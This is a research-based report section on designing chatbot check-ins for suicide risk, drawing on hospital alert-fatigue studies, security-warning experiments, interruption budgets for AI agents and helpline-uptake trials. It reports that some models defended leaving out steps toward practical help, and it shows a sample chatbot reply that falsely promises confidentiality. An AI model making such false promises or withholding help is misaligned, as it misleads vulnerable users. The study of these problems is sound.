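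## Keeping repeated check-ins from being ignored

Good timing helps with a single check-in, but a crime writer whose drafts trigger several helpline cards in an afternoon may stop reading them by the third. Hospitals and software companies have struggled with this problem for years because doctors and computer users see the same kinds of warnings again and again. Nearly all the evidence below comes from hospitals and software companies, and none of it follows people in crisis through repeated check-ins.

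### Why people stop responding

Habituation and learned distrust both contribute to alert fatigue. People who are habituated to an alert respond to it less because it is familiar, which can happen even if the alert is always right. Learned distrust comes from repeated false alarms, which lead people to believe that the next alert is probably false too, so they may notice it and still ignore it.

Habituation starts quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* found that activity in the brain's visual processing centers dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* explains this with the theory that people form a mental model of a signal when they first see it, then pay less attention to later signals that match the model. A signal that looks different gets their attention back, and the model fades if they don't see the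 signal for a while.

Learned distrust can be reasonable. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quotes a participant who found the alerts in the hospital's record system ineffective: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". But distrust can spread to alerts that deserve attention. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that doctors also miss the true ones.

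Habituation and false alarms need different remedies, because a new design can restore attention lost to habituation but won't reduce false alarms. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined whether habituation or overload mattered more for 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. In overload, clinicians receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones and learn that many are unreliable.

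The records fit overload better than habituation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for false alarms because there were more than a million alerts, too many to check by hand. Habituation would predict a steady decline in acceptance over time, but six newly introduced reminders showed no such decline.

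The study was observational, so clinicians who received more repeats may have differed in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, so habituation may still affect some alerts. The finding about repeats is the most useful one for chatbots, because a company can avoid repeating a check-in even if it can't make its detector more accurate.

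### What happened when hospitals cut or ranked their alerts

Most research on alert fatigue concerns software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, such as combinations of drugs that interact. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The problem has lasted, and *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated an average override rate of 79.8% for warnings about drug interactions.

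A doctor who overrides a drug warning may have read it and known that the patient had taken both drugs safely for years, so an override doesn't prove alert fatigue. Estimates of inappropriate overriding in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of its 44 studies looked at patient outcomes. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

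If a chatbot showed a helpline card for every flag and only 12% of the flags were correct, users would dismiss 88% of the cards even if they all reacted ideally. A high dismissal rate is therefore better evidence of an inaccurate detector than of user fatigue. Better evidence of fatigue would be a fall over time in how often users open the card after clearly saying that they are thinking about suicide.

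Surveys can reveal problems that override rates miss. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of the doctors surveyed found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread. The hospital then removed less important alerts, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests those alerts had been doing little good.

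Cutting alerts does not necessarily make people pay more attention to the rest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that stopped showing warnings about interactions of intermediate severity. The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians then canceled rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. This small rise may not reflect closer attention, because clinicians may always have taken the remaining, more severe warnings more seriously. They responded no better to warnings about duplicate prescriptions, and slightly worse to warnings about allergies.

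The percentages also imply that clinicians canceled about 3,280 orders after an alert in the five months before the change and about 2,910 in the five months after it. The hospital avoided some 22,600 interruptions but lost perhaps 370 cancellations. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how many of those lost cancellations would have protected a patient, which the study did not measure.

Ranking alerts by severity looks more promising. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, and its staff complied with 29% of them, compared with 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital used "hard stops", which don't let the doctor go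 ahead, so its doctors had no choice. Moderately severe alerts make a fairer comparison, and compliance with those was also 29% against 10%. Other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the gap, though the result fits the card-game experiment in which people preferred signals that matched the value of the hints.

### The trial of suicide-risk alerts for doctors

The strongest evidence for interrupting anyone about suicide comes from a six-month randomized trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025). Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but the clinics did not screen every patient for it.

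When a patient checked in, a statistical model used their diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or higher, the software randomly chose one of two alerts for the clinician. The interruptive alert was a pop-up window and an icon in the panel that summarized the patient's record, and the icon stayed after the clinician closed the window. The passive alert showed only the icon, with the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician had to move the pointer over it to see the same window.

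The model selected 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 121 of the 289 visits with a pop-up (42%) and in 12 of the 307 with only the icon (4%). The rate was about 11 times as high with the pop-up. The 18-fold difference that Walsh and colleagues describe is a difference in odds. Clinicians did not always record an assessment after deciding to make one, and their notes contained an assessment for 22% of the visits with a pop-up and 4% of the visits with only the icon.

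A year earlier, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. So the passive icon did worse than no alert at all, as well as much worse than the pop-up. The comparison with the previous year was not randomized, so the difference may have another cause. But because the software randomized visits rather than clinicians, the same clinician could see both versions, and some may have come to rely on the pop-up as their cue to ask.

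The trial can't show that the pop-ups prevented any harm, because the researchers found no record of a suicide attempt, suicidal thoughts or a psychiatric admission within 30 days in either group. The model's average estimates implied that about 19 of the 561 patients would attempt suicide in that time, so either it greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics or the records missed some attempts.

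The trial also didn't test alert fatigue much. The 71 clinicians received about four pop-ups each, on average, in six months, whereas a typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study received more than 4,000 reminders a year. A suicide-risk pop-up that appeared every morning might have been much less effective. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* found that an alert about sinus infections also changed what clinicians did. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% before the alert to 30% afterward, though this study had no randomized comparison group.

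Both results concern clinicians, who lose a few seconds to a pop-up and then decide, as part of their job, whether to raise a sensitive subject in person. A chatbot's check-in instead interrupts the person who may be in danger. The Vanderbilt trial is therefore better evidence about how to alert a company's human reviewers, who might easily overlook a small icon beside a conversation, than about how forcefully to question a user.

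### Security warnings that change their appearance

Computer security warnings interrupt the person at risk, so in that respect they are closer to a check-in, but people ignore them too. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Krol and others (2012) in which 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and over half of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. A chatbot's users may therefore already be somewhat tired of other companies' pop-ups, even if the chatbot shows few of its own. In another experiment they cite, by Sunshine and others (2009), people remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and did the same with new ones even when the risk had changed. A user who dismissed a helpline card while writing fiction might also dismiss one during a crisis.

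Vance and colleagues studied habituation over longer periods than earlier researchers had. They first scanned the brains of 15 people once a day for five days while showing them 40 security warnings, each four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied in appearance, for example with a red background, an added symbol or a jiggling animation. Brain activity and eye movements both showed attention declining within each day and across the week, though less for the varied warnings. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

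They then tested behavior outside the laboratory by having 102 students use their own phones to install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. The apps came from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested certain permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording them through the microphone at any time. They had also warned that students could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

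At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those who saw varied designs rejected 76%. Varying the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline. Students also took warnings more seriously after at least a day without one, whichever design they saw.

Students in both groups may have learned to distrust the warnings, which could explain part of the decline. Almost two-thirds of the warnings listed only harmless requests, and nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app. But harmless requests were equally common in both groups, so the changing design probably explains the difference between the groups.

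A chatbot could borrow the idea without copying the designs. A jiggling or flashing helpline card could easily seem alarming or frivolous to someone in distress, and the experiment doesn't show how such a person would react. Changing the content is safer. A second offer can refer to what the user has just said and suggest something other than a phone call if the user ignored the number last time. The helpline number should stay in the same place so that someone who finally wants it doesn't have to search for it.

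### A budget for interruptions

A company can also limit how often its chatbot interrupts. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested this on AI agents that handle customer service tasks, such as exchanging an order or finding a product. Their interruption budget limits how many optional questions an agent may ask during a task. Once the agent reaches the limit, the software blocks further optional questions and the agent continues without the answers. Required exchanges, such as checking the customer's identity, don't count toward the limit.

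The researchers also measured the burden of each question:

cost of a question = 1 + difficulty + avoidability

An AI judge rated each question's difficulty and avoidability from 0 to 1. A clear question that only the user can answer gets an overall score of about 1, while a confusing one that the user has already answered gets close to 3. Two human annotators then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the cases where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher total score more tiring.

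Across eight models, limiting agents to one, two or three questions cut the total burden of their questions by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively. The agents kept 86% to 94% of their task scores, but those figures understate the loss, because agents that asked nothing already did fairly well. A one-question limit kept only 49% of the improvement that came from asking questions, and a three-question limit kept 80%. Instructing the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden by just 16%, so a company that wants fewer check-ins probably needs to enforce a limit outside the model.

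A budget doesn't help an agent choose which questions to ask. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a review step that compared each proposed question with a record of the user's earlier replies and a summary of the task so far, then approved, improved or blocked it. This cut the cost by another 13% at the same budget, mostly by removing questions of little value. Without the record and summary, the review step blocked good and bad questions alike. Even with them, the agents sometimes wrongly decided they knew what a shopper wanted because they mistook options listed on a product page for the shopper's preferences. A crisis detector could make a worse version of this error by treating an old "I'm fine" as a current answer.

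Another AI model played the users in all these tests, and a simulated customer does not get tired or lie about being safe. A missing answer can also do far more harm in a crisis. An agent that runs out of questions may buy the wrong size, but a chatbot that runs out of check-ins could stay silent when someone describes a plan to die. A fixed cap is therefore reasonable only for weak flags. Explicit statements of intent should be exempt, just as identity checks were in the experiment. The right size for the cap is unclear. Even for hospital alerts, which researchers have studied for decades, *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* describes the best volume as unknown.

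### Rules for repeated check-ins

This research suggests some workable rules, although nobody appears to have tested them together in a chatbot. The simplest is never to show the same card twice in a conversation. If the chatbot has nothing new to offer and the user has written nothing new that suggests danger, it should not show another card. This matters most when the detector rereads the whole conversation with each message, because one worrying remark could otherwise trigger a new card every time.

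A chatbot should also remember a refusal, as the Lumière prototype did and the Office Assistant did not, and it should record what the user refused. Someone who closes a helpline card within a second may not have read it, and someone who says "I don't want to call anyone" has turned down a phone call without denying suicidal thoughts. In the second case, the chatbot can stop suggesting the call and keep talking with the user about what is wrong.

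A refusal should make the next check-in harder to trigger, not impossible. In the earlier worked example, a correct question was worth 20 and a needless one cost 1. Suppose that each refusal doubles that cost while the benefit stays the same:

| Refusals so far | Cost of a needless question | Ask again above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 8 | 28.6% |

A new flag that is right 12% of the time would justify asking again after one refusal but not after two. One that is right 71% of the time would justify asking again even after three. The doubling is only an illustration, and a company would have to learn from its users how quickly repeated questions become annoying.

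When risk clearly rises, the chatbot should reset the count. A user who dismissed a card after a vague remark on Monday has not refused help with the plan they describe on Thursday. The referral laws in California and New York may require a new offer anyway, and companies shouldn't assume an earlier dismissal cancels that duty.

Help should also stay available when the chatbot is not checking in, for example through a permanent link in the menu. The Vanderbilt pop-up did this with an icon that remained after the clinician closed the window. A permanent link interrupts nobody and lets a user who has refused a card change their mind without having to ask. It can't replace check-ins, because the icon alone prompted very few clinicians to act, and someone who is not already looking for help may never notice a link.

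Remembering refusals conflicts with privacy. A record that someone declined a helpline also shows that a chatbot once flagged them as possibly suicidal, which could be damaging if an employer, a relative or a court obtained it. Yet a chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations will repeat the unwanted offer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, memory improved the agents' questions. Most of the improvement came from the summary, and a little more came from the exact record of users' replies. A chatbot may therefore work nearly as well without keeping people's exact words.

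A note about a refusal can contain even less. A company could store only the type of offer and the date, delete the note after a few weeks, and never keep the message that prompted the offer. But a chatbot can't tell that risk has risen since the last refusal unless it also remembers how high the risk was then, which is more revealing than the refusal itself. The chatbot could instead reset the count whenever a user states a plan or an intention to die, because recognizing such a statement requires no history. It would then miss a slow worsening across several conversations, which OpenAI designed its temporary safety summaries to catch.

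## Wording the check-in and choosing the help it offers

People sometimes refuse a check-in because of how it is worded or what it offers, and asking less often doesn't fix that. A helpline card can appear at a good moment, for the first time, to someone who really is in danger, and still suggest what they opened the chatbot to avoid. The evidence on wording is closer to the real situation than the research on interruptions, because several of the studies recruited people who had been suicidal or in crisis. But most of it is what people remember or say they would prefer, and the trials that measured what people did next had conflicting results.

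### What people with recent suicidal thoughts want

Varadarajan and colleagues first collected 3.3 million Reddit posts from 33 communities, including ones about depression, therapy and ChatGPT, and used software to pick out 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress. They read 230 posts closely and listed themes, such as why people had turned to AI and what they wished it had done differently. Researchers who applied the themes independently often disagreed, so the list is more useful as a source of survey questions than as a finding, and the team used it that way.

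All 202 adults who then took the survey had had recent mental health concerns, and just over half had wished to be dead or thought about killing themselves in the past year. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%). About half as many said that professional help cost too much (30.7%) or was not available soon enough (29.2%). About one in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have nobody to watch him if the respondent were hospitalized.

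The survey asked people to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and partly wanted to do it. Respondents ranked six possible replies. Three put outside help first: showing standard crisis resources at once, acknowledging the person before showing the resources, or connecting the person to a human immediately. The other three put the conversation first. The chatbot could ask a few safety questions and then tailor its suggestions, ask what kind of help the person wanted, or keep talking and give resources only if the person asked or was clearly in danger.

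The top-ranked response was to acknowledge the person and then show resources, ahead of showing the same resources immediately. The difference may be a single sentence, so any company whose helpline card appears with nothing before it could easily make this change. Respondents were split over an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. A company that looked only at the average would miss that about a quarter of respondents ranked this option last.

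Preferences also varied with risk. The researchers scored each person from +3, for ranking all three outside-help replies at the top, to −3, for ranking all three at the bottom. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had them, and +0.07 among those with at least two markers of high risk. The people a company would most want to refer to outside help are therefore the least keen on being referred. But a score of +0.07 means they had almost no preference on average, not that they opposed being given a helpline number.

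These rankings concern an imaginary person who has said outright that they are suicidal. They don't show how someone would react to a question about suicide after one gloomy remark, and a preference stated in a survey may not hold during a crisis.

### A professional, a friend or a helpline

Nearly nine in ten respondents said an AI had suggested professional or crisis support to them at least once, and most of them thought it should. But people who received these suggestions more often were not detectably more likely to say they had contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; the data were compatible with values from 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00). They were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggestions of professional help were.

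These are associations between things people remembered about the past year, so they don't establish that chatbots should recommend friends instead of helplines. Someone who tells a chatbot about a supportive sister will probably get a suggestion to call her, and would have been more likely to call her anyway. Most respondents were also already in treatment, so they learned little from a suggestion to see a professional. The result is a reason to test suggestions about friends and family, and it also suggests that professional referrals shouldn't be counted as a measure of help.

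Ajmani and colleagues found a similar gap in the written testimony of 53 people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. Afterward, 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One person was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep. But only four of the 53 described being actively suicidal when they opened the chatbot, so many of the others may have had no reason to call a suicide line.

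Ajmani and colleagues explain the gap with a model of behavior change in which people contemplate an action, prepare for it and then act. Someone who describes their distress to a chatbot has usually accepted that they need help, but may be far from ready to speak to a stranger on the phone. A helpline number is useful only to a person who is ready to act. The researchers therefore define a responsible intervention as one that leaves the user better prepared to take a positive, evidence-based step and de-escalates any harmful step the user intends.

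In practice this means what they call a bridge conversation, in which the chatbot helps the user think of one person to contact, work out what to say and decide when to say it. One of the 16 mental health experts they interviewed suggested asking whether the user had a person or place to go to for support the next day. The chatbot can also break contacting someone into smaller steps. Varadarajan and colleagues propose helping the user draft a short request, or just a message asking whether a friend is free to talk, which is much easier to send than an account of wanting to die.

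In a bridge conversation, a chatbot can also talk with users about the worry of being a burden. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley (2022) in which people who needed help underestimated how willing others would be to help and overestimated the inconvenience. The experiments did not involve suicidal people or unsafe relationships. A chatbot could reasonably mention that people are often more willing to help than we expect, but it can't promise that a particular friend will be kind.

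The chatbot also should not assume that the people closest to the user are safe to tell. In the testimony study, 40% of respondents had turned to AI after something distressing happened with another person. One had no support except a boyfriend, who was himself the problem. Another was LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived among people likely to be hostile. A standard line about reaching out to friends and family would have shown either of them that the chatbot had not accounted for what they wrote. The chatbot can avoid this mistake by asking who the user feels safe talking to.

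No trial cited here has tested bridge conversations against a plain referral. Ajmani and colleagues say a bridge conversation may not suit someone who needs help immediately. Drafting a text to a friend takes several minutes, so a person who plans to act tonight should see the emergency options first.

### Why a generic referral can feel like a rejection

Someone who sends a suicidal friend a helpline number and says nothing else has given good advice, but the friend may conclude that the sender doesn't want to hear about it. A chatbot's referral can have the same effect, particularly on a user who chose the chatbot because they felt like a burden to everyone else. That user may feel they are being sent away here too.

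Putting the number first makes this worse, because it takes the place of an answer to what the person has just said. This probably explains why survey respondents preferred acknowledgment before resources. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience a chatbot's refusals during mental health support, treats the referral that follows a refusal as a separate phase with its own effects. Varadarajan and colleagues cite it for the finding that generic referrals can overlook a user's circumstances and rupture the support they were getting.

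The information may also be familiar to the user. One Reddit user in Varadarajan and colleagues' study complained that a crisis reply would make no difference in an acute crisis because it contained only what they already knew. Many people who have been suicidal for years could recite the hotline number. A reply that only repeats it leaves out what the call would be like, whether they can text instead, and what to do if the last call went badly.

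Generic replies may harm users as well as annoy them. In the survey, 81.2% of respondents had received generic or repetitive responses from an AI, and those who received them more often tended to report more bad outcomes, such as feeling worse or more alone. The correlation was 0.37, nearly as strong as the one for excessive agreement (0.39). Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that designers should treat generic wording as a safety problem, not just a matter of style. The correlation doesn't establish that generic replies cause harm, since people who feel worse after a conversation may also remember it as more generic.

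### How often chatbots leave the help out

In October 2026, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, measured how well models respond once someone is clearly in distress (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, *DistressBench*, 2026). Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' side of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation had its own checklist of what a good reply should do, with about ten items on average. An AI model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians then rewrote them heavily. Three AI judges marked the replies of 25 models.

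The median model met 98.2% of the criteria for not moralizing, 82.5% of those for recognizing the crisis, 70.3% of those for pointing to practical help, and 46.0% of those for de-escalation. Several models met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but fewer than half of those for de-escalation. The replies did not improve as the simulated user moved from planning to acting.

When models fully recognized a crisis, they still missed at least one recommended step toward help 35.3% of the time. Press coverage made this sound worse than it was. The summary of the *Time* article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) says that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". But Rein and colleagues read a random sample of 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help. The other 5.5% offered none, which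 works out to about 2% of all conversations in which a model fully recognized the crisis. The usual fault was vague or incomplete help, such as a general suggestion to seek support where the clinician had wanted a particular service or safety step.

The scoring also penalizes some replies that a user might prefer. The judges marked only the last reply in each conversation, so a chatbot that follows the rule of not showing the same card twice would lose points. In 21% of the incomplete multi-turn conversations, the model had offered a route to help earlier and did not repeat it. Longer replies also scored higher, although someone in acute distress may not read a long reply. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

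One experiment in the paper helps explain why models leave out steps toward practical help. The researchers showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one that met a criterion the model had failed and one that did not, and asked which was better to send. The models could mostly tell which reply met the criterion when given its wording, but they did not prefer that reply without the wording. When the difference was a missing step toward practical help, they defended the omission in 39.4% of their written explanations. A company that wants specific referrals probably has to ask for them explicitly, because a general instruction to be supportive leaves the model to decide what support involves. Rein and colleagues don't claim that the clinicians' view is always correct.

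The clinicians disagreed most about how a reply should recognize distress. Some thought it had to name the distress, while others accepted a reply that showed understanding without naming it. A check-in can satisfy both groups by naming the concern and referring, in the same sentence, to the user's own words that raised it.

### Trials of getting people to use a helpline

Ajmani and colleagues cite Gould (2025), an evaluation of the 988 line, as evidence that helplines reduce callers' immediate risk. But getting people to call is difficult. Search engines have shown helpline notices for years, and according to Ajmani and colleagues, these have largely failed to increase use of the lines.

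A possible remedy is to find out what is stopping someone from using a crisis service and address it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a trial of this on Koko, an anonymous app where people post about their problems and support one another. Over six weeks, classifiers and human moderators flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services, and the app then asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to try one.

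Only 21.8% said "very likely". Everyone else in that half could choose from a menu of five common objections, and each choice brought up a reply of two or three sentences. Users who feared that a call would bring the police, for example, read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. The researchers acknowledged in the replies that each worry had some merit. They left one of the most common objections off the menu, that the person was not in danger and could handle things alone, because the app could not verify this and contradicting it might feel dismissive.

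About 11 hours later, people who had received this extra step were 23% more likely to say they had used a crisis service. The result is based on the 41.3% of participants who answered the follow-up questions. Response rates were almost equal in the two groups, which makes a serious bias between them less likely, but those who did not answer were slightly more often at high risk. Participants may also have interpreted "used" loosely. Among people who had told the app it had flagged them by mistake, 40.7% later said they had used one of the services. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some of them had really been in crisis, though a few may only have opened a link.

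A Dutch trial measured behavior more directly and found no benefit. Van der Burgt (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, studied visitors to the website of the national helpline, 113, who had scored high on a self-test for suicidal thoughts and said they were not very likely to make contact. Each chose a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems were not serious enough. Half then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotes from counselors and from someone who had sought help, while the other half read general advice. Everyone then saw two buttons, one to leave and one to reach the helpline.

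Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of those who read general advice. The difference could easily be chance. But the trial was large enough to make an improvement like the one on Koko, which would have raised the figure to about 44%, unlikely in this setting. People who read the tailored message rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 out of 5, compared with 2.55), but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they did.

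More than a third of the trial's reluctant participants pressed the button, whichever group they were in, and that may be more interesting than any difference between the groups. Normally, fewer than 10% of the site's high scorers go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The comparison is rough, because the participants had volunteered for a study and choosing between two buttons is not the same as finding a page. Still, asking people what was holding them back and then giving them an easy, direct choice may have mattered more than the persuasive text shown in between. A chatbot company could test this without writing any persuasive text.

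*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) tested the Koko approach with 74 people who had recently had suicidal thoughts and were surveyed on their phones several times a day for two weeks. Whenever someone reported some intention to kill themselves, an automated tool confirmed that they were distressed, offered resources and answered objections. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and responded 87% of the time. None of them reported using a crisis service afterward. Their most common reasons were that the services would not help, that they wanted to handle things alone, or that it would take too much time or effort.

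This study had no comparison group, and the tool appeared whenever people rated their intention above 1 on a 0-to-10 scale, so many of those moments may not have called for a helpline. The study does show that engagement is a poor measure of success, because ResourceBot would have looked very successful to a company that counted only how many users opened it.

Together, the trials weakly support answering objections. Doing so takes little effort and may help some people, and the Dutch participants who got answers were a little more satisfied. But the most common objections are hard to answer with facts. On Koko, people most often said that they "just want to chat" or that their thoughts were too intense. A better phone number doesn't give someone who just wants to chat what they are looking for.

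### Help that asks less of the person

A chatbot can also offer something the user can do without contacting anyone, such as a single-session intervention, a short exercise designed to be useful even if the person never comes back. This format suits people seeking help because, as Ajmani and colleagues note, the most common number of therapy sessions people attend is one. They describe a study by Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022) that offered such an exercise to people who searched the social network Tumblr for terms related to suicide or self-harm. The exercise reduced self-hate, which is worthwhile but different from getting someone to a helpline, and the participants were already searching for the subject when the offer appeared.

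Helping people organize their thoughts may be useful in itself. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 98 respondents answered a question about resisting suicidal or self-harm urges. Those whose AI had more often helped them organize their thoughts were more likely to say they had delayed or avoided acting on the urges. The correlation was 0.39, the strongest for any behavior the survey covered. This doesn't show that the help caused them to hold back, but chatbots do it well, and a person who wants to chat might accept it.

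Caring contacts require even less of the user. They are brief messages that express concern for someone who has been at risk and request nothing in return, not even a reply. This makes them attractive for a chatbot, since they don't give the user another question to dodge. However, no trial cited here tests caring contacts from a chatbot, and there is little research on unrequested messages to people at risk online. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review of easily accessible help for suicidal people, found 24 studies, of which only three concerned such messages. In two of those, the messages responded to social media posts, and in the third, to an online self-assessment.

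A note from a nurse who remembers the patient shows that a person took the trouble to write, but the same note from a chatbot could look like one more attempt to bring the user back. Someone else might also see the chatbot's message on the user's phone.

### Why scripted concern sounds false

For *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek asked 80 smartphone users about times they had disliked how software spoke to them. Eleven of them then spent a week collecting examples and discussed them in interviews and workshops. Participants objected to apps that behaved like worried parents, which the researchers call "mothering", and to apps that played on their feelings with lines such as "I miss you". Friendly phrases also seemed insincere when the message was obviously generic or the company plainly had something to gain.

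Nearly all of this concerned everyday software, not crisis support, but the same reasons apply. A friend who says "I'm worried about you" knows the person, has noticed something and will probably keep worrying. None of that is true of a chatbot that sends the sentence to a stranger because a classifier flagged a message, and the user knows it. The phrase leads the user to judge the chatbot as a friend, and the chatbot fails by that standard.

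Respondents to Varadarajan and colleagues' survey seemed to value honesty more than warmth in an AI that gives emotional support. Of the seven qualities they rated for importance, the AI's honesty about its uncertainty and limits scored highest, at 4.46 out of 5, followed by openness about the limits of privacy (4.34). Warmth came last but still scored 3.99, and most people who had experienced warmth from an AI approved of it, so these results don't justify a cold, official tone.

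The chatbot should make statements the user can check. A user can disagree with "That sounds exhausting" because it describes their own situation, but they have good reason to doubt "I care deeply about you," which is about the chatbot's inner life. Mentioning a detail the user has shared conveys attention better than an adjective does, because a generic script could not include that detail.

Designers should be especially careful about what a chatbot promises. People whose AI had more often promised confidentiality, or encouraged them to keep talking to it, also tended to report relying on AI more, though the associations were modest and causation could run either way. A promise of confidentiality can also be false if reviewers may read the conversation or the system may alert someone, and a user who finds that out during a crisis is unlikely to confide in the chatbot again.

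### A poor check-in and a better one

The comparison below is an illustration, and nobody has tested either version on people in crisis. Suppose a user in the United States asks a chatbot to shorten a cover letter, mentions that it is their sixtieth application, and adds that they don't see the point of being here anymore. They might mean the job market, the city or their life.

| Part of the message | Poor version | Better version |
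|---|---|---|
| Opening | "I'm so sorry you're feeling this way. I care about you deeply." | "Sixty applications would wear anyone down. You also said you don't see the point of being here anymore." |
| Question | "Are you safe?" | "I'm not sure how you meant that, so I'll ask directly: are you having thoughts of suicide?" |
| Room for error | None | "If I've misread it, tell me and we'll go back to the letter." |
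| Helpline | "Please call 988 immediately." | "If you are, you can call or text 988 at any hour. It doesn't have to be an emergency." |
| Other help | "Reach out to friends, family or a mental health professional." | "Or we could think of one person you'd feel all right talking to, and work out what to say." |
| Closing | "I'm always here for you, and everything you say is safe with me." | "I'm an AI, so I can't see how you're doing unless you tell me." |

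The better opening mentions two things the user wrote, so they can see what prompted the question. The poor one claims a feeling without giving a reason. Its question is also unclear, because "safe" could refer to a violent partner or an unlocked door, and someone with suicidal thoughts but no plan might truthfully say yes. Research on asking about suicide gives little reason to avoid the word "suicide".

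The wording should leave room for error because the chatbot may well be wrong. On Koko, about 18% of the people flagged said they were not in crisis, and another 17% said they had been writing about someone else. To allow for that second group, the better version could add, "or are you worried about somebody?"

Both versions give the number, which California and New York may require some chatbots to do here anyway. The poor version phrases it as an order and implies an emergency that the user may not recognize. The better one mentions texting, for people who dread a phone call, and addresses the most common doubt in the Dutch trial, that the problem is not serious enough. It then offers a small task as an alternative. "Friends, family or a mental health professional" is too general to direct the user to anyone in particular.

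The poor version ends with the promise that everything is "safe with me." That would be false for any chatbot that can alert a relative or pass conversations to human reviewers.

At about 100 words, the better version is also long for a reply to a remark that was probably about the job market. A designer could send only the opening, the question and the admission that the chatbot may have misunderstood, with the phone number on a small card beside them, and send the rest only if the user says yes. The next message should ask whether the person is thinking of acting on those thoughts today. If so, the chatbot should give the emergency options first. If not, and the person says they don't want to bother anyone, the chatbot could offer to help write a text that only asks a friend whether they are free this evening.

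## Leaving the user in control of the conversation

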